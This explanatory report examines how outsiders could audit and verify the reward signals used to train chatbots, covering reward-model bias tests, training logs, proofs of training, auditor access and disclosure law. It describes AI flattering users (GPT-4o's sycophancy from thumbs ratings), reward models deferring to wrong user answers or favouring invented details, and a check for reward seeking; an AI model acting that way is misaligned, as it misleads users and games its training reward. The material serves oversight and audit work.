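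None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* included access to training data, so the benchmark does not show how much that access would have helped. An agent also only had to name the behaviour to succeed, not identify its cause. Users named GPT-4o's behaviour within a weekend, but its cause remains disputed.

A reward may not have caused the behaviour. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found much the same for sycophancy in three open models. An auditor who suspects a reward should therefore first compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. If the behaviour was just as strong before reinforcement learning, the auditor should look at the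 fine-tuning examples instead.

### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

If a developer released the reward model it had trained on thumbs ratings, outsiders could ask directly whether that model favours flattery. They would write two answers to the same prompt, one flattering and one candid, that are otherwise as alike as possible, and compare their scores. Over $n$ prompts, the average preference for flattery is

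$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[r\big(x_j, y_j^{\text{flattering}}\big) - r\big(x_j, y_j^{\text{candid}}\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x_j$ is the $j$-th prompt and the two $y_j$ are the answers to it. If $d$ is positive, the reward model favours flattery on average. The share of pairs in which the flattering answer wins is also worth reporting, because a few extreme scores can dominate an average.

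The pairs should be equally long, since reward models often favour answers simply for being longer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to several superficial features of answers, and found that the models preferred padded answers about 60% of the time. Yet in the paper's sample pair for sycophancy, the neutral answer has nine words and the flattering one has 24. If many of the test pairs were like this, some of the measured preference for flattery could be a preference for length.

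Rewriting an answer can also change more than the feature under test. If a language model adds flattery to an answer that a person wrote, the two versions will differ in style as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had the language model rewrite the answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because both had the model's style.

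One study used 100 prompts in which the user expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Each prompt had a pair of answers, one more flattering than the other, which three people judged and four open reward models scored. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but they often disagreed with people about when it was better. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it in about 75–85% of pairs. A developer that replaced users' ratings with a chatbot's might therefore end up with a more sycophantic reward. Unlike users who click thumbs up or down, however, the people in the study were not judging answers to their own prompts.

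Bharadwaj and colleagues also traced some preferences to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. An auditor with access to a developer's thumbs data could calculate the same kind of figure for flattery. The researchers then trained the reward models on additional pairs that marked the answer with the unwanted feature as worse. This reduced the average gap between the models' preferences and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

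Multiple-choice questions allow the two candidate answers to be matched almost perfectly. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. The candidate answers are single sentences that differ only in the option they name. The table gives the share of cases in which a reward model that had favoured the correct answer switched to favouring the user's wrong suggestion.

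| Open reward model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

The same reward model could defer to a suggested answer rarely on one test and half the time on another, so a single sycophancy score would hide this variation. The researchers also tried to remove the internal signal for agreement from each reward model. This cut the BigBench figure for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised the arithmetic figure for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 75.6% to 88.7%. Deference to a suggested answer is only one part of sycophancy, and the test would not detect a reward model that gives higher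 scores to compliments.

An outsider who has a reward model, but doesn't know how much weight the developer gave it in training, can tell which answers it favours but not how much it changed the chatbot. In the odds formula for a weighted sum of rewards, a thumbs reward with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{wd/\beta}$, where $d$ is how much higher the thumbs reward scores that answer than the alternative. If $d$ is 0.5 and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.05, a weight of 0.1 raises those odds 2.7 times, and a weight of 0.3 raises them 20 times. Another reward could also cancel this effect, so the outsider would need to score the same pairs of answers with every reward the developer used.

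Matched pairs also test only for habits that testers have thought of, and nobody would have written pairs with and without goblins before the goblins appeared. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a program that searches for unexpected habits. A language model proposes features that the reward model might favour, working from answers and their scores. Other language models then edit answers to add or remove each feature, with instructions to change little else and keep the length similar. The program keeps the features that the reward model rewards and a separate judge model marks down, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

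Wang and colleagues applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Of 17 suspected biases, 10 held up on prompts the search had not used. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to political questions. A chance typo in one sampled answer had led the search to misspellings and repeated words, and then to triple spaces.

A more worrying bias concerned questions about events that never happened. The reward model scored answers with invented details 2.52 points higher on average than answers without them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap would imply that people prefer the invented details about 93% of the time. The judge model preferred them only 16% of the time. Some biases appeared only on certain topics. For example, the reward model strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. An auditor looking for flattery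 should therefore include emotional and personal conversations in the tests, since users are most likely to reward flattery there.

The search requires only the ability to submit answers and receive scores. If outsiders had been able to do this with OpenAI's Nerdy reward, they could have tested whether it favoured answers that mentioned goblins over equally playful answers that didn't. OpenAI's own comparison left this unclear.

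## Confirming that a disclosure is true and complete

If OpenAI let outsiders submit answers to a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they could learn which answers that model favours. They would still have to rely on OpenAI's statements that it had trained GPT-4o with the same reward model and that its list of reward signals was complete. Outsiders can check statements like those against the chatbot's behaviour, the developer's training records, a repeat of part of the training, or cryptographic evidence. Each of these checks needs more cooperation from the developer than the one before it.

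### Behaviour and training records

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test whether it behaves as a disclosure suggests. If a developer announces that it has dropped its thumbs signal but the next version flatters users just as much, the announcement may be false, or the flattery may have survived in fine-tuning examples, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Behaviour that fits the disclosure is also weak support, since many combinations of signals could produce it. Searching the training data was important to success in Anthropic's blind auditing exercise, but people who can only chat with a model can't do that.

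An auditor inside the company can read the configuration files, which set the reward signals and weights for a training run, and the logs, which record what happened during it. A false weight would show up at once. If the logs hold each answer's total reward and its score on every signal, the auditor can also check whether the disclosed list accounts for the total:

$$e(x, y) = R(x, y) - \sum_{i \in \text{list}} w_i\, r_i(x, y)$$

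An answer's logged reward can be written as $R = \sum_i w_i r_i + e$, where $R$ is the total before any rescaling within a group of answers, $w_i$ and $r_i$ are each signal's disclosed weight and logged score, and $e$ is the part of the total that the disclosed signals don't account for. If a primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs feedback has a weight of 0.1, an answer that scores 0.6 on the first and 1.2 on the second should have a total of 0.66. If the logged total is 0.71, something undisclosed added 0.05.

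The auditor has to sample steps from across the whole run, because a signal may be active for only part of it. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Ten steps picked at random would all miss a period that long about 7% of the time, and twenty would all miss it about 0.5% of the time.

This sum does not show what went into a reward model. If some of the primary signal's training labels came from return visits, its scores would still add up and $e$ would be zero. The same is true if clicks only helped choose prompts, fine-tuning examples or the version to launch, so the auditor needs the records of those decisions as well.

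### Repeating the training with one signal removed

Records can show that a developer used a signal, but not what difference it made. Measuring the difference requires an ablation, such as repeating the reinforcement learning with the weight on thumbs feedback set to zero. Repeating the full disclosed recipe also helps, because producing a model that clearly differs from the released one suggests that the disclosure is incomplete.

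Random variation between training runs complicates both comparisons. Suppose sycophancy rates across runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even if thumbs feedback had no effect, one run with it and one without would differ by 5 points or more about 24% of the time. With four runs of each kind, the averages would differ by that much only about 2% of the time, but the runs would cost four times as much. An auditor who can't afford this could use a smaller model or a shorter run, but would then have to argue that the result carries over.

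Setting the weight to zero also leaves every other use of clicks in place. If the developer had picked its training prompts from conversations that users rated, both versions would learn from those prompts, and the comparison would not show the effect of picking them that way.

### What a fully open release allows

Outsiders can already do all this with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute released the models' parameters, all the training data, the code and recipes, the training logs and thousands of copies of the models saved during training. OLMo 2's final training stage, adapted from the institute's Tülu 3, uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example whether a sum is right. Anyone can run such a program on an answer and get the same score the model got in training.

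This openness has let outsiders make their own findings. Because OLMo 3's intermediate copies were public, Yang and colleagues could measure sycophancy after each stage of training, and vigji could test whether the model had become a reward seeker.

This kind of work requires more than a list of rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that researchers usually study reinforcement learning on models whose earlier training data is secret, which limits what they can learn about the role of that data. The institute therefore released a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pre-trained model, and removed any reinforcement learning prompts that overlapped with the earlier data, so that improvements can't come from questions the model had already seen. Even with every reward weight for GPT-4o, an outsider could not separate the effect of the rewards from that of the "fresher data".

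Reproducing a model from released data, which an outsider can download, takes far less compute than reproducing the data. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating synthetic training data for OLMo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU hours, or nearly seven months on 1,000 GPUs.

A company that trains a chatbot on private clicks cannot openly release that data, because the conversations belong to users who did not agree to publication. An outsider could not collect equivalent clicks either, because users were reacting to one version of the chatbot at one time, and their reactions would change with the version. The reward is also a trained model's prediction of what users like, and there is no correct answer to check it against. An auditor given private access could rerun OpenAI's training on the original clicks, but readers would have to trust the auditor's report.

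### Commitments and proofs of training

Cryptography could reduce the need for that trust. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. If OpenAI had published hashes of its reward settings during GPT-4o's training, an auditor could now check that the company had not altered the files since. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applies hashes to training data and acknowledges that the method guarantees only that the developer used the data it provided. The method would not show whether the labels in that data came from clicks.

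In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any method of convincing an outsider of which data produced a model. One of their techniques relies on models temporarily overfitting to examples they have just been trained on. An auditor with copies of the model saved during training can test for this overfitting on a particular example. For user feedback, the auditor would also have to examine the reward model's training, since the chatbot may never be trained directly on users' clicks.

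A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that a computer did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove its entire training run this way while keeping its data secret. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody does this for large models. An earlier system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than a chatbot. At that rate, 1,700 steps would take 18 days, and each step of a chatbot's training involves far more computation.

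Researchers have therefore tried to prove less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a claimed dataset without proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of parameters. Its proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update, changes a setting or exceeds a quota for some kind of data. A developer could set the quota for click-selected examples to zero, but the proof would be reliable only if someone had labelled those examples honestly.

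Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs and leave out its training. The auditor chooses the test after the developer commits to the model's parameters, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Because reward models are built in much the same way as these models, a developer could probably use a similar method to prove how its thumbs reward model scores flattering and candid answers while keeping the model private. But this would not prove that the developer had trained its chatbot with that reward model.

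### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For now, outsiders who want more than the developer's word mostly depend on people with access to internal information. The closest precedent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, not which rewards it used. But the internal data it received included measures of reinforcement learning, as well as measures of pre-training, computing power by area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts, according to the list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

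METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and included about 15 interviews, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

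METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

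Readers can examine the published benchmark analysis, in which the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. They have to trust METR's account of how the hidden evidence narrowed that range, and its rough guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. A reward audit would face the same problem, because in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it can't share publicly. Under these terms, an auditor might be allowed to confirm a list of signals but not to publish their weights.

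Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know this only because METR reported it. A developer facing a reward audit could withdraw the weights in the same way, so the auditor's right to report refusals matters as much as initial access.

A report without redactions isn't necessarily better evidence than a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. These METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they saw much less that the company might want to hide than reviewers with wider access would have.

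### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which help readers tell a light review from a deep one. The proposed audits cover safety and security, including social harms such as addiction to AI, so they would cover a claim about retention signals. The table applies the levels to a list of reward signals. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

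| Level | Time and access | What an audit could catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, company statements about training | Glaring conflicts between the list and the documents provided | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs and training data, records of computing power, interviews | Wrong weights or unlisted signals in the sampled records | Signals in unsampled runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
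| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, logs and data, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

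At AAL-1, readers would still largely have to take the developer's word for a reward list, because the auditor receives only statements about how training worked. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which someone would compare the list with logs. METR's work at Anthropic falls somewhere between these two levels, since METR had detailed internal data but did not test the unreleased models and lost the check on computing power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

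Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that auditing is the right place to start. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Her objection has less force for reward signals, because an auditor could verify or refute a claim like "the thumbs signal had a weight of 0.1" more cleanly than "the model is safe".

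### Why omissions are harder to detect

An auditor can refute a false weight with one configuration file. If a signal was omitted, the auditor has no particular file to look for, and finding nothing may only mean that the developer handed over the wrong folder. Random sampling can find an omitted signal only if the developer's records include the relevant run. If the signal appears in 1% of the records, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

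A disclosure can also be incomplete when every statement in it is true. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same document for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers with only the public version could not have known what was missing.

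Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards against selective disclosure, including comparing public and private documents, sampling logs at random, providing protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, and compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. If a developer's processors were busy for 100 days and the disclosed runs account for only 80, the auditor can ask about the other 20. Compute accounting would reveal a hidden training run but not an extra reward within a disclosed run, because adding a reward takes almost no additional computing power. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

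Honest mistakes can also distort a summary. METR (2026) used non-public materials to review an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. A developer could make a similar error by recording "no information" about a signal as "not used".

### When a disclosure expires

Even a complete disclosure describes only one version of a model. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, and OpenAI trains GPT-5's router continuously, so a list of signals or weights could be out of date before an auditor finishes checking it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a reward disclosure, new post-training, a new reward model or a retrained router should all count as changes.

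An auditor also has to confirm that the version they examined is the one people use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5. A published hash would let an auditor recognise the audited parameters, but users never receive the file to check against it. Auditors at AAL-2 would instead compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and public models. This comparison might miss a small update to the rewards, because it is meant to recognise a model, not to explain its training.

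### Testing the claim "no retention signal was used"

Suppose a developer claims that it did not optimize a new chatbot for return visits. The auditor first has to settle what the claim covers. On a narrow reading, it means only that reinforcement learning did not reward return visits. On a broader reading, it also means that the developer did not use return visits to label data for reward models, select training examples or choose which version to launch. The auditor should get the developer to confirm or deny each of these uses in writing, for a named version and for the earlier models it was built from.

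If the developer says it used no retention signal, an auditor cannot repeat the training with that signal removed. The auditor can instead trace the released model back through its training runs and datasets, and trace data on return visits forward from the database where the company stores it. The second search does not depend on the developer's list of signals, because a database can log every program that reads it.

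| Record requested | What it could reveal | Gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Index of training runs, checked against records of computing power | A run missing from the disclosure | Small runs, or runs on computers outside the records |
| Reward settings and per-answer scores | A direct or unlisted reward | Return data used inside a reward model |
| Code and data that produced each reward model's labels | Labels based on whether users came back | Labels bought or inherited without their history |
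| Access logs for the return-visit database | Any training program that read the data | Copies exported before logging began |
| Selection rules for prompts and fine-tuning examples | Preference for conversations with returning users | Examples written by an older model trained on retention |
| A/B test results and launch memos | A version chosen because people returned to it | Decisions made in unrecorded conversations |
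| Studies comparing possible signals with retention | A signal chosen because it predicts return visits | Motives that nobody wrote down |

Suppose the auditor finds no return data in the rewards, labels or selection rules, but learns from a launch memo that the developer chose among four candidates partly by how many users came back within a week. The narrow claim is then well supported, but the broad one is false. OpenAI's reported choice of HH would make the broad claim false for the same reason.

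The last row of the table is the hardest to resolve. Meta's paper records that retention influenced the company's choice of hearts, but at a company that kept no such record, an auditor would find an ordinary reward for hearts and no sign that retention influenced the choice. The auditor could still calculate how well each reward predicted return visits, but even a strong link would not show whether anyone had chosen the reward for that purpose. An accurate finding would therefore be limited: "In the records we examined, we found no use of return-visit data in training this version, but one of its rewards predicts return visits."

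## Choosing what to publish and what to show only to auditors

An auditor can confirm a developer's reward settings without publishing them, so someone must decide whether to show each item to the public, a small group of approved researchers, or only the auditor. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to inform regulators. The nonprofit Partnership on AI observes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors", and argues that such disclosure alone cannot create trust.

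### What EU law requires

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. It has to cover "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, why its various "parameters" matter. A thumbs signal used as a reward is clearly something the model is designed to optimise for, but the signal's weight is less clearly a parameter. In machine learning, the word usually means the internal numbers that training adjusts. Nobody could explain the relevance of billions of those one by one, so a regulator might read the word as covering settings such as reward weights, though a developer could dispute that reading.

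Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and far-reaching ones, must also describe in detail any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This includes post-training on user feedback, and a detailed description would need to cover the reward signals, although Annex XI doesn't mention rewards or weights by name.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply, includes a form for this documentation. The recommended length is 400 words to describe the whole training process, including its stages, techniques, assumptions and what the model is meant to optimise, and another 200 to give the reasons for the main choices. The form has no field for reward signals or weights. In its sample answer, post-training consists of ten passes over "a dataset of human preferences",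 to align the model with human values and make it more useful. A developer that followed this example would give the number of passes but not say whether the preferences came from paid annotators or users' clicks.

| Information in the form | AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is designed to optimise for | On request | Not required | Not required |
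| Reasons for the main training choices | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Whether the training data included user data | On request | Yes | Yes, in the separate training summary |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request. It can request only what is strictly necessary for its work, and must keep trade secrets confidential. But developers that sign the Code also agree to supply necessary information that isn't on the form. OpenAI has signed, so the office could ask it for exact reward weights if it could justify the request.

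Signatories must update the documentation when a model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. After an incident, the AI Office could compare the versions from before and after the update, but if neither lists the weights, the comparison won't show that one of them changed. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models, but only from 2027 for existing ones such as GPT-4o.

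The public receives only the training summary, which may not change when the rewards do. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that its descriptions of the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It already mentions that OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT. If the company added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a later update to GPT-5.2, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the summary could remain accurate without revision.

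### What US laws and regulators ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that harms users through flattery over many separate conversations falls outside this definition. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on severe harms. Neither law requires developers to list their reward signals.

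California's rule on redactions would be a useful model for reward disclosures. It lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If OpenAI followed the same rule for its rewards, readers would at least know whether it was withholding a signal's weight, the whole signal, or nothing.

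The FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, asked more directly about engagement. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots, using a power that allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. In its covering letter, the FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from user engagement, and how they test and monitor for negative impacts before and after release. A full answer from OpenAI to either question could describe the thumbs signal. The default period for the answers begins on January 1, 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so OpenAI's answers could also show whether it had rewarded thumbs ratings before April 2025.

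Even so, the public might not learn the answer. Companies can mark commercial information as confidential, and the FTC reports such information only in aggregate or anonymously. A published study could report that several chatbot companies reward user reactions, with no company named.

State officials have made the broadest demands. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). They warned that giving human feedback "too much influence" can make a chatbot more sycophantic, citing rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an example (Attorneys General, 2025). Their source for this was OpenAI's May 2025 post, so the letter doesn't independently confirm what happened to GPT-4o.

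The letter contains 16 demands. Several concern the companies' decisions and outside checks on them:

- Companies should keep revenue optimisation separate from decisions about model safety.
- Independent auditors should examine the models, and state and federal regulators should be able to review the audits.
- Academics and civil society groups should be able to test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.
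- When a company detects sycophantic outputs, it should publish the specific changes it makes to "training data, fine-tuning, and evaluation frameworks".

The last of these comes closest to requiring reward disclosure. If it had applied to OpenAI in 2025, the company would have had to disclose more than that it had "changed how we use feedback". OpenAI might still have argued that a reward weight is not training data, fine-tuning or an evaluation framework. The attorneys general could close this gap by adding reward signals to the list.

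The attorneys general also want companies to teach their sycophancy policies to everyone who provides human feedback. A company can do that for a few thousand paid annotators, but not for the millions of users who might click thumbs up or down.

The letter isn't a law, but its signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be violating existing laws. They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026. By late 2026 Florida, whose attorney general had signed the letter, was among the states suing OpenAI. A settlement could make some of the letter's requests binding.

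### What companies disclose voluntarily

The companies have not filled this gap themselves. In the 2025 edition of their transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the 13 companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Seven listed the capabilities they had tried to improve in post-training. The others tended to list what their models were good at, without saying whether they had trained for it.

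Companies are also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. OpenAI took part with its reasoning model o3. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, it earned one of the 34 points available for data, computing power and training methods, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It earned nothing for the sources of its user data, for notifying users, or for its training stages and objectives. Under training stages, OpenAI had said it had greatly increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but the scorers did not consider this substantive.

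A developer could have earned a perfect score while disclosing little about thumbs ratings. The scorers' sample answer on training objectives includes the statement that reinforcement learning "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments", which would be true whether the judgements came from annotators or from clicks. Their sample answer on user data names two products, a chatbot and a social media platform, but omits what the developer did with the data. Another indicator could fix this by requiring developers to name each reward signal and the people whose judgements or reactions it predicts.

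IBM earned all 34 of the same points, which shows that a company can disclose far more than OpenAI does and stay in business. Wan and colleagues concluded that the differences between companies mostly reflect how much each prioritizes transparency. But IBM focuses on business customers, and companies that do so were consistently more open than those that serve consumers. A developer that trains on clicks from a mass-market chatbot may have more to lose by describing its methods in detail.

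### Reward Reports

In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a format for documenting rewards, called Reward Reports, which record what an AI system optimises, why its developer chose that goal, and what happens after release. They intended the format for systems that learn from feedback. A one-off description of such a system soon becomes outdated because the system changes its users' behaviour and then learns from the result. A chatbot that trains on thumbs ratings, changes its tone and then collects new ratings is one example.

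The table lists the six parts of a Reward Report and what each could have contained for the April 2025 update.

| Part of the report | What it covers | For the GPT-4o thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| System details | The system's owner, version and dates | The March and April versions, and the team responsible for each |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures of success, other measures to watch, and known ways to fail | Why OpenAI added thumbs, with sycophancy as a measure to watch |
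| Institutional interface | Who deploys the system, whom it affects, and how they can object | How users can learn what their clicks do, and how to report harm |
| Implementation | The reward, the data, the algorithm and any engineering tricks | How clicks became scores, and how OpenAI combined them with other rewards |
| Evaluation | Tests before release and the standard for passing them | A/B results, expert testers' concerns and a sycophancy test |
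| System maintenance | When to update the report, what triggers a review, and a log of changes | The rollback, and what OpenAI later changed about its use of feedback |

Separating measures of success from measures to watch could have helped OpenAI before the launch. The company used thumbs ratings both as a training reward and as a measure in its A/B tests, and it had no release test for sycophancy. Someone filling in the measures to watch would have had to name one that the model was not being trained to improve, or leave that part visibly blank.

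A developer could complete the implementation part of a Reward Report with a sentence about "user satisfaction" and never mention a weight, or the spread and KL penalty needed to interpret one. It could also write a complete report and keep it private. Reward Reports would therefore work best with a fixed list of required items and a rule about which parts the public sees.

### Lessons from social media ranking

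Social media companies face a similar choice about the formulas that rank posts in people's feeds. The weights in Facebook's formula became public through leaked documents. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. The company's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

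Anyone could understand a weight of five and ask why anger should count for more than approval. But the evidence that angry reactions were correlated with misinformation came from internal studies in the same leak, not from the weight. For GPT-4o, the equivalent would be the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, together with any retraining experiments OpenAI ran after the rollback.

When Twitter, now X, released its weights in March 2023, it also published much of its ranking code. Programmers found labels in the code that marked whether a tweet's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used these labels only to collect statistics, and it deleted the labels. Nobody had thought to ask about such labels before the code came out, which is an argument for publishing the actual settings as well as a summary.

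Twitter published the weights it used to score tweets, but withheld the trained models that predicted how people would react to a tweet and the data behind those models. The weights multiply these predictions, so outsiders could not calculate the score of a real tweet. A chatbot developer that published its reward weights but gave no access to its reward models would leave outsiders in much the same position.

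X disclosed less about weights in January 2026, when it published the code for a new ranking system. Readers can see which reactions the system predicts, such as likes, replies, reposts and blocks, and that it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. The release leaves out the weights. A chatbot developer would be making a comparable disclosure if it named all its reward signals and explained how they combine, but gave no numbers. Outsiders could check whether a signal such as "time spent reading" was on the list, but not whether it mattered.

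The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use and why some criteria matter more than others, but it doesn't require them to publish exact weights. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act has no comparable requirement to explain a chatbot's rewards to the public.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers can object that publishing their reward signals would help competitors, but how much it would help depends on what they publish. The name of a signal reveals very little, especially when users can see the thumbs buttons and Meta has described its own use of hearts and thumbs in detail. An exact weight is also hard to reuse, because it applies to the scores of one particular reward model. A rival that copied a thumbs weight of 0.1 would get a different result if its own reward model's scores varied more.

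The objection is much stronger for the reward model. It condenses what a company has learned from a large number of user reactions, and a rival could use its scores to train a chatbot without collecting any reactions of its own. A complete recipe, with every weight, threshold and training schedule, can also save a competitor many failed experiments.

The commercial value of reward settings fades with time. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, so the reward weights used to train it should be worth little to a rival now. If OpenAI objects that its current models use similar settings, it could show those settings to an auditor, who could confirm the overlap, and publish only the ones it no longer uses.

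Users' privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations they gave feedback on. People discuss their health, marriages and employers with chatbots, and removing names often doesn't protect them, because the details of a story can identify the person who told it. Publishing a signal's name and weight doesn't raise this problem, since neither contains anything a user wrote.

Developers can also publish summary figures that don't expose anyone. They could give the number of ratings used in training, the share that were positive, and a breakdown by topic and country that leaves out very small groups. These figures would show, for example, whether emotional conversations made up a much larger share of ratings than of use. Researchers who need to read the conversations could do so inside the developer's secure systems and take out only statistics.

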